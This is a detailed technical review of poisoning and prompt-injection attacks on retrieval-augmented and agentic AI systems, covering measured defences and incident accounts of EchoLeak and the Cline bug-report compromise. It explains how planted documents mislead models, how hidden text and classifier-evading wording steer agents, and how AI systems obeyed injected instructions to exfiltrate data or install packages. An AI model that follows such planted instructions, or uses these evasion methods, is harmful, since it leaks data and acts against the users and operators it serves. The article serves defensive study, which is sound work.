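A reviewer might notice five near-identical tickets about refunds, and later attacks try to use only one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that labels the true answer as outdated and the false one as current.

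*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a planted document that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. With one document per question, this method produced the false answer for 61–91% of questions across three datasets and four small open models. Under the same limit, the *PoisonedRAG* method did so for 22–46% of questions and the stronger version of CorruptRAG for 55–77%.

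On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions with *PoisonedRAG* and only 47% with ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG changed about twice as many answers or more, so ranking doesn't explain the difference. A story about why the facts changed probably works better alongside genuine passages because it gives the model a way to reconcile them with the false one.

Lu and colleagues also made the attack easier by indexing only 115–127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, alongside 100 planted ones. The MS MARCO index had 9,139 genuine passages, and the attack succeeded least often there, at 61–63%.

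*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) targets models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The planted document imitates that reasoning. It opens as the target model usually does, works through evidence in the same order and arrives at the false answer. After each failure, an attacking model uses the target's reasoning to identify why it rejected the document, then revises the text, for up to three rounds. One document per question misled Qwen3 on 71–80% of questions and GLM-4.5 on 52–71%, depending on the dataset. Without the revisions, the rates were 34–47% for Qwen3 and 21–39% for GLM-4.5. Documents tuned to one model usually did worse against another.

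The success rates in the table below come from different models and collections, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. In every attack listed, the attacker knows the question in advance.

| Study | Goal | Planted texts per question | What else the attacker needs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Chosen false answer | 5 | Nothing about the target system | 91–99% (PaLM 2) |
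| Lu and colleagues | Chosen false answer | 1 | Nothing about the target system | 61–91% |
| Chang and colleagues | Planted instruction | 1 | Access to the embedding model or a similar one | 2–80% (GPT-4o, stealing keys) |
| Song and colleagues | False answer through imitated reasoning | 1 | Repeated use of the target, with its reasoning and sources visible | 52–80% (Qwen3 and GLM-4.5) |

### Who could add the text, and what would they know?

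All of these attackers can add text to the collection but can't edit or delete what is already there. How realistic that is depends on the source. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia edits, fake news sites and insiders, and cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Sending an email takes no permission, and a single email was enough to exploit EchoLeak, a data-theft flaw made public in 2025. Anyone can also file a ticket that the support assistant might retrieve.

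An attacker doesn't need to know a question's exact wording. Thousands of customers ask about refunds in much the same words, and a planted text needs only some of them. Sung and colleagues tested this on 162 long scientific queries, planting five texts per query built from a few of the query's terms, chosen at random. With two terms, about a fifth of the total, a planted text reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four terms, one did for 89.5%. Rare or unusual questions are much safer because attackers can't prepare for them.

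Optimised triggers also depend on knowing which embedding model the target uses. Chang and colleagues found that a trigger built on the smallest Qwen3 model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, while triggers built on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, found a similar split in a test of only three scenarios, using 156,777 documents from a security company. Attack texts prepared for a different collection failed in all three, but those prepared with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second each time.

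*AdversarialCoT* requires the most access to the target system. Song and colleagues call their setting a black box, but the attacker sees the model's reasoning and the list of retrieved documents after every attempt. A product that shows neither would remove most of that feedback.

### Do hybrid search and reranking stop planted text?

Many real systems rank documents by more than embedding similarity. Hybrid search also uses a keyword score, which is higher for documents that contain the question's rarer words. Chang and colleagues tested neither hybrid search nor reranking, and acknowledge that either might weaken their attack.

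Thornton tested hybrid search against an attack that works only if the search returns two planted documents together, one of which looks harmless. On 67,941 posts from a security forum, embedding search returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, while hybrid search returned both in none. The planted text was tuned only for its embedding and apparently contained too few of the query's words to rank well on keywords.

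Thornton then tuned the documents for both scores at once, and hybrid search returned both documents in all 25 trials. The reported success rate of 20–44% can't be compared with the original 38%, because it counts only attacks whose documents also stayed out of the results for harmless questions. By that stricter standard, the original attack on embedding search succeeded in 6% of cases. The tuned attack also ran on a sample of only 2,000 posts. The experiment therefore can't show whether hybrid search helps against an attacker who prepares for it, though the paper concludes that it still makes attacks harder.

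An attacker can get a planted text past hybrid search without any tuning by copying the question into it, since the copy contains all the question's words. Sung and colleagues planted texts that began with the full question, and hybrid search ranked at least one of five in the top ten for 100% of SciFact queries and 91% of queries in a medical collection. With a single planted text, the figures were 100% and 89%. Their hybrid used an old method for the meaning-based half, but a modern embedding model tested separately was no better at keeping planted texts out. They measured only what the search returned, not whether a model then used it.

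Reranking weakens attacks more when they aren't designed to get past it. A reranker reads the question and each candidate passage together and tends to prefer passages that answer the question directly. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran *PoisonedRAG* against six models, first with plain embedding search and then with chunking and reranking added. The attack's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. Chunking often split the text the attack relied on, and the reranker gave the surviving pieces low scores.

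They then wrote planted texts in which each passage makes sense and answers the question on its own, and tuned them against a reranker similar to the target's. The success rate rose to 89–96%. Chunking and reranking therefore protect a system mainly from attackers who haven't planned for them. Even that protection may be weaker in practice, because the chunks in these tests were only 128 to 512 characters long. Ordinary systems often use longer chunks of several hundred tokens, which could hold a short planted text whole.

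### Do stronger models resist false passages?

Stronger models seem to resist planted instructions better than planted falsehoods. Chang and colleagues planted an instruction to answer every question with "Yes", and most of 11 open models obeyed it almost every time when the search returned it. GPT-4o, working as an email agent, obeyed a similar instruction in at most 16% of trials. Open models with 32 billion parameters did no better than small ones, so size doesn't explain the difference.

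Song and colleagues compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason. A planted command to ignore the other passages worked on 65% of questions with the ordinary model and 32% with the reasoning one. The success rate of a false passage in the style of *PoisonedRAG* fell only from 58% to 51%. When Nie and colleagues tested the same attack without a reranker, it succeeded on 88% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with GPT-4o, 87% with DeepSeek-R1 and 91% with the much older and weaker LLaMA-2-7B.

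Thornton's paper covers the newest models, though GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer current. Planted documents that recommended dangerous changes to security settings succeeded in 46.7% of cases on GPT-5.3, 53.3% on GPT-4o, 60% on Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4. Each model faced only 15 scenarios, so the gap between GPT-5.3 and Sonnet is two scenarios. The measure of success is also crude. It matches the reply against the planted text, so a reply that repeats the dangerous steps to warn about them might count as a success. An AI judge found a safety violation in only one of Sonnet's 15 replies and in five of GPT-5.3's.

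Those documents gave advice that safety training teaches models to treat with caution, but a false refund window contains no such warning sign. A model may have learned in training who runs a famous company, which could lead it to question a passage that names someone else, but it has no independent information about one shop's returns policy. If the genuine policy has dropped out of the top results, even a more capable model has nothing to check the claim against unless it searches again.

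## How can a document collection be screened for planted text?

Defenders can try to keep planted text out of the collection, to stop the search from returning it, or to limit how much a single passage can change the answer.

### Before a document enters the index

The simplest measure is to restrict who can add text. The support company could keep staff articles and customer tickets in separate indexes, and search only the articles when a question is about policy. A ticket that mentions a two-year refund window would then never be retrieved for a policy question, however closely it matched. The search would also miss useful information, since tickets often contain fixes that nobody has written up. Separation fails if an attacker takes over a staff account, and it isn't possible for an assistant that searches the open web.

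Separate indexes depend on good source records. Since authorship can change partway through a document, the company should record the author, account and date for each chunk. These records also let it undo one person's additions later.

Text extraction can pick up text that readers can't see, such as white text on a white background, comments in a web page's code, or zero-width characters. A reviewer could therefore approve a document without knowing what the model will read. Software can strip the hidden text or compare the extracted text with what the page displays. It can't delete every invisible character, though, because Persian and several Indian scripts need some of them for correct spelling. Neither method catches false claims in the visible text.

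A duplicate check can miss planted texts, even though attackers who plant several for one question often produce near-copies. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) removes a passage if its cosine similarity to a higher-ranked one is at least 0.98. In one example, five planted passages put the town of Macungie, Pennsylvania, in the wrong county. The reported distances imply that the closest two had a similarity of about 0.94, so the check removed none of them. Two legitimate passages about the town had a similarity of 0.95, so any threshold low enough to remove planted passages would also have removed a legitimate one.

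Anomaly checks can also miss planted text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) tested a common check that rejects documents with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Ordinary documents from Natural Questions scored 143. Documents with machine-optimised strings of tokens usually scored much higher, in one case 12,021. But documents with the user's question pasted in scored 119, and documents that a language model had rewritten to match the question scored 74. The check would therefore pass both of these kinds more readily than ordinary documents.

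### Weakening planted words at retrieval

Some documents rank well only because an attacker has added a few words to them. Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defences against such documents. Both change how the search scores documents, without changing the answering model.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, for example five, and embeds each fragment separately. It then averages the embeddings for every possible group of three fragments, which gives ten averaged embeddings per document, each stored in a separate index. The system searches all ten indexes and keeps the documents that appear most often across the results.

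If the attacker's words are in two of the five fragments, nine of the ten groups of three contain at least one bad fragment. If the system joined each group's text before embedding it, the attacker's words could raise the score of all nine. Averaging the fragments' embeddings instead dilutes a single bad fragment with two clean ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume in their analysis that a group ranks too highly only if it contains both bad fragments. Only three of the ten groups do, so under that assumption the planted document loses the vote.

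RAGMask retrieves more candidate documents than the model needs. It masks a short run of tokens in a candidate, embeds the document again and measures its similarity to the question. If the similarity drops by more than a set amount, those tokens stay masked. RAGMask repeats this along the whole length of every candidate, then ranks the cleaned versions. For example, a ticket with the customer's question pasted at the top should lose the pasted text and rank where it would have ranked without it.

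The tests used Natural Questions and FiQA (a collection of 57,638 financial documents), with three planted documents per question. The table shows percentages for Natural Questions, averaged over four embedding models. An attack counts as a success if the search returns a planted document, even if the answer doesn't change.

| Outcome | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns a planted document (question pasted in) | 71 | 1 | 6 |
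| Search returns a planted document (rewritten by a language model) | 80 | 5 | 7 |
| Search returns a genuine document, with no attack | 74 | 49 | 61 |

With RAGPart, the share of questions for which the search found any genuine document fell by 25 percentage points, so it is hard to accept Pathmanathan and colleagues' description of the loss on ordinary searches as minimal. The RAGMask column also combines attack figures for ten-token masks with ordinary-search figures for single-token masks. A separate FiQA test with ten-token masks shows the trade-off more clearly. A strict setting cut the attack success rate from 95% to 7% and the success rate of ordinary searches from 74% to 66%. A lenient setting kept ordinary searches at 74% but let 49% of attacks through.

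Neither RAGPart nor RAGMask needs extra calls to the answering model. RAGPart stores ten embeddings per document instead of one. With ten-token masks, RAGMask embeds a 300-token candidate another 30 times, although embedding models are small and can do this in parallel.

RAGPart and RAGMask both miss false documents that are on topic. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. It resembles a question about France's capital as much as a true document does, and it has no added words to remove. False passages like this can rank highly without a question pasted into them, so the two methods are better suited to stopping a seller who wants a product to appear in unrelated searches.

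### Giving each passage one vote

If planted text is retrieved anyway, the system can stop it from affecting how the model reads the other passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach in a system called RobustRAG. The model answers the question several times, each time from one passage or a small group, and software combines the answers. A planted command to ignore the other documents can't affect the answers from other calls, because the command isn't included in those calls.

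Suppose ten passages each produce an answer about the refund window, and "30 days" beats "60 days" by 7 votes to 3. An attacker who replaces one passage can at most narrow the lead to 6–4, but one who replaces two can force a 5–5 tie.

Xiang and colleagues give a general condition under which planted passages can't change the winner of a vote like this. Planted passages push the lowest-ranked genuine passages out of the results, so the researchers count only the votes of the genuine passages that remain. The winner can't change if its lead among those votes is larger than the number of planted passages.

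| Planted passages | Honest votes left, at worst | Lead | Lead needed | Final vote, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–3 | 3 | More than 1 | 6–4 |
| 2 | 5–3 | 2 | More than 2 | 5–5 |

The condition agrees with the simple count. Two planted passages produce the worst case only if both passages they displace counted as votes for 30 days. If both had counted as votes for 60 days, the remaining honest votes would be 7–1 for 30 days, and the attacker's two votes could only narrow that to 7–3.

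Real answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "30 days" and "you have a month". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answer generated from each passage, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps the keywords that reach a threshold. A planted passage can therefore raise any keyword's count by only one. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

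The published theorem covers this keyword version. For a given question, a checking program sorts the honest keywords into those certain to survive, those certain to be dropped, and those an attacker could cause to survive or be dropped. It generates an answer for every combination of keywords in the last group and records the worst score. Under the theorem, no attacker within the limit can push the score below that value, even one who knows the whole system and can plant any text. If the last group has more than 15 keywords, the program certifies nothing.

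On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. It had a certificate for 38% of the questions. Most of the evaluation assumed one planted passage in ten. In tests that also included Natural Questions and writing short biographies, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to around 10%. Reading ten passages separately takes eleven model calls instead of one.

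This kind of certificate applies only to test questions, because the checking program needs the honest passages and the correct answer as inputs, and nobody knows which passages are honest for a live question. The 38% is therefore a reason to trust the method on similar questions, but it doesn't show whether a particular reply to a customer is safe.

Reducing passages to keywords also loses information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to keep. A small model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers, which takes 45 comparisons for ten passages. The software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the answering model those passages in full. In the example, it would keep the seven passages that support 30 days.

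This made the most difference to long answers. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, biographies scored 80 out of 100, compared with 81 for the undefended system and 61 for RobustRAG. On Natural Questions, accuracy without an attack was 66%, almost the same as for the undefended system. When one of the ten passages contained a planted instruction, accuracy was 60–65%, depending on the passage's rank, compared with 31–41% for the undefended system. The method calls the answering model as many times as RobustRAG does.

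If two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG prefers the one with the higher-ranked passages, so in a 5–5 split it chooses the set containing the top result. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where search companies have spent two decades making the top rankings hard to manipulate. An ordinary company index lacks that protection. Since *PoisonedRAG* texts often rank first, this tie-break would often favour the attacker.

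ReliabilityRAG also has a theorem, but its conditions are stricter. Planted passages can make up at most a fifth of the total, and the contradiction checker must be very accurate. With eight honest passages, it must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than one time in 16. With forty, the limit is one in 80. The checker that Shen and colleagues use is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those tests involve a different task, but they give little reason to assume an error rate near 1%. The theorem also guarantees a high chance of success only when there are many passages, so it gives no definite probability for ten.

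Given fifty passages, the system draws 20 random pairs, favouring high-ranked passages, and answers from each pair. A planted passage in 50th place did no measurable harm to GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, but this is weak evidence of robustness because, with the weights used, that passage has only about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the pairs. A planted passage in first place cut accuracy from 69% to 61%.

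### Deleting passages that agree too closely

Unlike a vote, GuardRAG treats close agreement between passages as a warning sign, because planted passages for the same question tend to repeat one false claim in similar words. Genuine passages usually vary more.

GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by the distance between their embeddings. It sets the grouping distance separately for each question. In one example about a goalkeeper's award, each of the five planted passages had a neighbour within 0.36, while every other passage was at least 0.61 from its nearest neighbour. GuardRAG set the grouping distance halfway between, at 0.49, and the planted passages formed one group. It then scores each group of three or more passages, giving higher scores to groups that are large, tightly packed and close to the question, and deletes the highest-scoring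 group.

Jiao and colleagues tested this with planted texts from *PoisonedRAG*, using 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the three datasets. Every method received the same ten passages, three or five of them planted.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
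|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 31 | 71 | 81 |
| RobustRAG | 27 | 33 | 28 | 70 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 17 | 41 | 15 | 40 |
| GuardRAG | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

With GPT-4o and five planted passages, ReliabilityRAG did worse than no defence. Its tie-break may be the reason, since the planted passages made up half the total and probably ranked near the top. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two older systems, because neither has any guarantee when half the passages are planted. The situation is still realistic, since an attacker decides how many texts to plant.

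Filtering accounts for most of the improvement. With Llama-2-13B and three planted passages, doubling the number of passages from five to ten reduced the attack success rate only from 76% to 74%. Filtering the original five reduced it to 8%, and doing both reduced it to 3%. GuardRAG makes no extra model calls and took 7.7 seconds per question, compared with 12.0 for RobustRAG and 11.3 for ReliabilityRAG.

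Honest passages can also agree closely. In the Macungie example, GuardRAG grouped the five planted passages with four honest ones and deleted all nine, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still named the right county, presumably from its training, but its training would not have covered one shop's refund policy. On questions with no attack, accuracy was 90%. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, accuracy fell to 72% and GuardRAG deleted 36% of the honest text.

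Attackers who know about GuardRAG can also spread out their texts. In the stronger of two tests, the attacker wrote 15 candidates, used feedback from the defence to pick the five that clustered least, and succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence. In the other test, the attacker tried to split five passages into separate groups of three and two, and the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. This test is weak evidence about separate groups, because GuardRAG deletes only one group per question yet removed 99% of the planted passages, so the two groups must nearly always have been grouped together.

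### Removing one passage at a time

Another way to find a planted passage is to take it out and see what happens. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer once from all the retrieved passages and then once more with each passage missing. Every passage i gets the score

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH),

where s is the cosine similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, and ΔH is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the passage is gone. The filter removes the passage with the highest score.

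Suppose a planted ticket gets the assistant to answer "two years" despite four help articles. Removing the ticket changes the answer to "30 days", and with invented values of s = 0.6 and ΔH = 0.4, the ticket scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Removing any one article changes nothing, so the articles score close to 0. If the attacker plants two such tickets, neither stands out, because removing one leaves the other in place and the answer stays at "two years". Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose repeating the removal several times, but they haven't measured whether that works.

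Their main result is an attack success rate of zero on Natural Questions, but the test conditions make it much less striking. They planted at most one passage per question, which is the case the filter handles best. They made the planted passages themselves, by having a language model alter genuine ones, and did not try *PoisonedRAG*. They ran each defended test once, replacing 10% or 30% of the passages in a set of 1,000 questions with false versions.

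The attacks were also weak even without the filter. At the 10% level, a planted passage was among the retrieved candidates for only 69 questions, and with an ordinary retriever and no filter, it misled the model on about 10% of them. At the 30% level, the figures were 190 questions and about 5%. The filter therefore stopped roughly 7 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in one test and 10 in the other. Even zero successes in 69 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

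An earlier layer of RAGuard trains the retriever to rank altered passages below genuine ones, but this did not clearly help. The trained retriever let through fewer attacks than the ordinary one at the 10% level and more at 5%, 20% and 30%, though all the counts were small.

The filter needs k + 1 model calls for k passages. Kumar and colleagues measured its side effects by checking whether the correct passage was still among the results, not by testing answers to clean questions. In the worst case, the share of questions that kept the correct passage fell from 32% to 27%. Some loss is unavoidable, because removing a passage that contains the one fact that settles a question changes the answer, just as removing a planted passage does.

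### When honest documents disagree

None of these post-retrieval filters can distinguish a planted claim from a true one that appears in few documents. Suppose the company shortens its refund window from 60 days to 30 and publishes one new article, while several older pages still give the old figure. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG would favor the old figure. RAGuard might remove the new article because it is the only passage that changes the answer. GuardRAG might delete the old pages, but it could just as easily delete the new rule if the company had copied it onto five product pages with slightly different wording.

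An attack can use the same argument as an honest correction. The CorruptRAG attack, for example, labels the true answer as outdated, which makes the planted document look exactly like a policy update. Comparing the passages won't distinguish the two, but a record of their sources will, because the update comes from a staff account and the attack from a customer's. Knowing who wrote each document is probably more useful to a company than any of these filters, although few studies have measured this.

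The voting defences also fail if planted passages are in the majority. An attacker can easily arrange this when the search returns only five results, as the original *PoisonedRAG* experiments showed. Retrieving more passages makes it harder, provided the collection has enough genuine documents on the subject. If a help centre has only one page about refunds, five planted tickets will outnumber it however many passages the search returns.

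Nearly all the success rates above come from tests against attacks that existed before the defence or that its designers made themselves. Xiang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned claims based on such tests, so they wanted a certificate. Their certificate covers attacks not yet invented, but only for some questions and a small number of planted passages.

### Finding the guilty documents after a wrong answer

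RAGForensics, a 2025 method, looks for the text that caused a wrong answer. It starts from the suspect answer and uses a language model to identify which of the retrieved documents support it, so it can't be used until someone, such as a customer, notices a problem.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that can be used without knowing the attacker's wrong answer in advance. It runs after retrieval and before the model replies.

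1. For each passage, TRACE calculates how strongly every token affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It does this with gradients, which measure how much a small change in a token's embedding would change that probability.
2. It picks out the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. A phrase that turns up in enough passages, for example four out of five, becomes a suspect.
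3. It repeats the calculation with the suspect phrase as the reply. If the same influential tokens recur across at least three passages, it raises an alarm.

The suspect phrase is often the false answer itself. In tests on *PoisonedRAG* attacks with five planted texts per question, TRACE detected 88% of attacks at this setting, averaged over three small open models and three datasets. It identified at least part of the false answer in 81% of cases. A more sensitive setting detected 95–100% of attacks but raised more false alarms. RAGForensics, which Chen and colleagues rebuilt with the same models, detected 85–99%. On Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE took about 1 second per question and RAGForensics about 9.

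When set to detect 88% of attacks, TRACE also raised an alarm on 13% of harmless questions. The rate was 39% on a set of only 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. If one question in a thousand were under attack, a 13% false-positive rate would mean about 150 false alarms for each real detection. Because of these false alarms, Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first check before a closer investigation. TRACE also needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, and it isn't designed to catch a single planted document because it depends on the same tokens recurring.

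These limits matter less after a complaint, because the company is then examining a single answer it doubts and can use slower methods. It could run the leave-one-out test from RAGuard, removing passages in pairs as well as singly. For ten passages, that takes 55 extra model calls, which is too many to run for every customer but reasonable for one investigation. Removing pairs would also expose two planted tickets when either one alone is enough to produce the answer, but it would miss three such tickets.

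Deleting the passages that caused the wrong answer may not be enough, because the attacker may have planted other tickets that the search didn't return. The company should search the whole collection for the false claim and review everything else from the same account. It also has to remove the matching chunks from every index, along with any saved summaries or solved tickets that repeat the claim, and then ask the original question again in several wordings. All of this depends on a log of which passages the model received for each answer.

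## How do tool results take over agents, and what has happened in real systems?

When a model can call tools, one sentence in a ticket can lead it to pay a refund or send an email before any staff member has read the ticket. Those actions are harder to undo than a wrong answer about refunds, which staff can correct once somebody notices it.

### One injection, from ticket to refund

Suppose an employee asks the support assistant to work through the open tickets. In one, a customer complains about a broken kettle and adds a sentence worded like an internal note. According to the note, a manager has approved a full refund, and the assistant should send copies of the other tickets to an outside address.

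1. The customer files the ticket. The company can screen it at this point, but it can't simply throw the ticket away, because the kettle may really be broken.
2. The assistant requests the ticket, and the tool returns all of it. A check at retrieval could pass on less, such as the order number, the product and a fault category that the customer picked from a menu. The planted sentence would then stay out of the context, along with everything else the customer wrote.
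3. The harness adds the ticket to the context. A detector has its last chance here to flag the sentence before the model processes it.
4. The model writes its next step, which should be a request for the order record. If it takes the note for a real instruction, it writes a call to the refund tool and another to the email tool. No outside program can intervene during this step, so the result depends on the model's training.
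5. The harness receives the two calls. Ordinary code can compare them with the company's rules before running them.
6. If the calls run, the tools report success and the loop continues. The ticket is still in the context when the assistant opens the next one, so the note may affect that case too. Starting each ticket with a fresh context would prevent this.

The check in step 5 is much better at stopping the email than the refund, because a simple rule can reject an address that belongs to no customer. A £40 refund on a £40 kettle breaks no rule, and code that receives only the call can't determine whether the model based it on the order record or on the note. To stop the refund, the check would have to require evidence that a customer can't type into a ticket, such as a scan of the returned parcel.

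### What can carry an instruction

The ticket is one carrier among many, and some carriers are not tool outputs at all.

- **Web pages.** The site's owner can plant instructions, and so can anyone who posts a comment. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a 2026 report on criminal forums, describes plans to put them in advertisements, which would spread them to sites whose owners had no part in the attack.
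- **Emails.** Anyone can send one, and an assistant that summarises an inbox will read it.
- **Calendar entries.** Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it. Proofpoint found a tool for sale that hides a prompt in the meeting agenda.
- **Code repositories.** Coding agents read bug reports, comments and documentation, much of it by strangers.
- **Tool descriptions.** Every tool comes with a short text explaining what it does and how to call it, written by whoever supplies the tool. The harness usually loads these texts before the first call, so a hostile sentence in one can affect how the model uses all the others. A screen that checks only tool outputs would miss it.
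- **Other agents' messages.** An agent that summarises a web page for a second agent may pass on an instruction without saying where it came from. Chang and colleagues suspected that something similar happened in their email experiments.

Blocking all text addressed to AI systems would also block some legitimate text. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) mentions a software supplier whose documentation includes a request that any AI reading it fetch an index file first.

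### Text that a person can't see

Any staff member who opened the kettle ticket would see the note. Attackers often hide their text from people, but much of it still reaches the model.

A web page is a file of text and tags, with style rules that control how a browser displays it. An extractor, which turns the page into plain text for a model, usually removes the tags and keeps the text between them without applying the style rules. White text on a white background therefore looks like any other sentence in the extracted text.

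Saxton tried this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, one visible and five hidden. Three of the hidden ones reached the model: a block with its display switched off, white text and a one-pixel element. The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image's description. This was one person's test on a home system, but the result follows from how extractors work. The table lists other common hiding places.

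| Hiding place | What extraction usually does |
|---|---|
| Page text styled to be invisible or moved off the screen | Keeps it |
| Comment in the page's code | Drops it, unless the tool gives the model the raw code |
| Image description | Varies: Saxton's extractor dropped it, but many that produce Markdown keep it |
| Structured data meant for search engines | Often drops it, though some agents read it deliberately |
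| Zero-width characters within the page text | Keeps them, unless software removes them |
| Invisible text in a PDF | Keeps it |

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a large survey of the web, found about 70% of planted instructions in places that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends with a page. Many of these would never reach an agent that receives only extracted text. But extraction also makes the remaining instructions look more like ordinary content, and the models tested followed instructions more often in plain text than in formats that kept the page's structure.

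PDFs have a similar gap because they contain directions for drawing the page as well as text that software can extract, and the two don't have to match. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that existed only in the extractable text. Both assistants pointed out that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed page but solved it anyway. They did not comply with stranger hidden requests, including one for a cryptographic signature.

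Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, so the test can't give a failure rate. It does show why detectors could miss such an attack, because the sixth quiz problem fitted the task and contained no command to ignore anything. A hidden extra line on a supplier's invoice would be just as hard to flag and could do much more harm.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the research group Aim Labs could extract company data by sending one email. The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on anything, but it worked only if the victim asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

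1. Microsoft used a classifier to keep injections away from the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through.
2. They made the email long and divided it into sections on common workplace subjects, such as leave and staff induction. A search system that stores text in chunks would treat each section as a separate possible match.
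3. Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions directed it to take the most sensitive item in its context and put it in the web address of an image.
4. Copilot's software removed outside links from replies, but it missed one way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which would send the data out without a click. A list of approved image sources should have blocked the request, but the list included a Microsoft Teams address that would forward it.

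The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, which kept it out of the sources that Copilot cited.

The classifier was the only one of these defences that judged the meaning of text. The link filter and the list of approved sources were ordinary code, which an attacker can't persuade to make an exception. They still failed, because such code covers only the cases its programmers thought of. These gaps are easier to close than a classifier's blind spots, since a programmer can add the missing link format to the filter or remove the address from the list.

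EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, with no confirmed loss. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity ratings for it, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The same record includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made three days after publication, that lists exploitation as "none".

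Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. A victim would have had little to report, because Copilot's answer would not have cited the email.

### A bug report that led to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent to read and answer new bug reports on GitHub, which hosts the code. The setup was much like the support assistant's, because anyone with an account could file a report, but this agent could also run commands on its machine.

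Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how a report's title could take over the agent. The harness pasted the title straight into the developer's prompt, so a screen for tool outputs would never have checked it. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message, with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. Installing a package can automatically run code inside it, so the model had no chance to inspect that code first.

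The agent did not have the keys for publishing Cline, but code running on its machine could leave files in a cache shared with the nightly release job, which did have them. The keys for publishing nightly test versions could also be used to publish the main product.

Up to this point, Khan had only demonstrated the flaw on a copy of the project. In a note collected by the AI Incident Database, he says he did not overtly test Cline's own repository. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no useful reply and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day.

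Someone else had probably already got in. Khan found failures in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February that matched the traces left by a tool he had published. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him and claimed to have working keys. Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong key. On 17 February, somebody used the key that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

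The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected than the headline implies, since automated systems also download packages.

Cline confirmed the harm, which was a stolen key and an unauthorised release. None of these accounts reports stolen money or customer data. The evidence that the thief got in through a prompt injection is good but less direct. Khan called the bug-report agent the most obvious route, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the theft to bug report 8904, which had an injection in its title.

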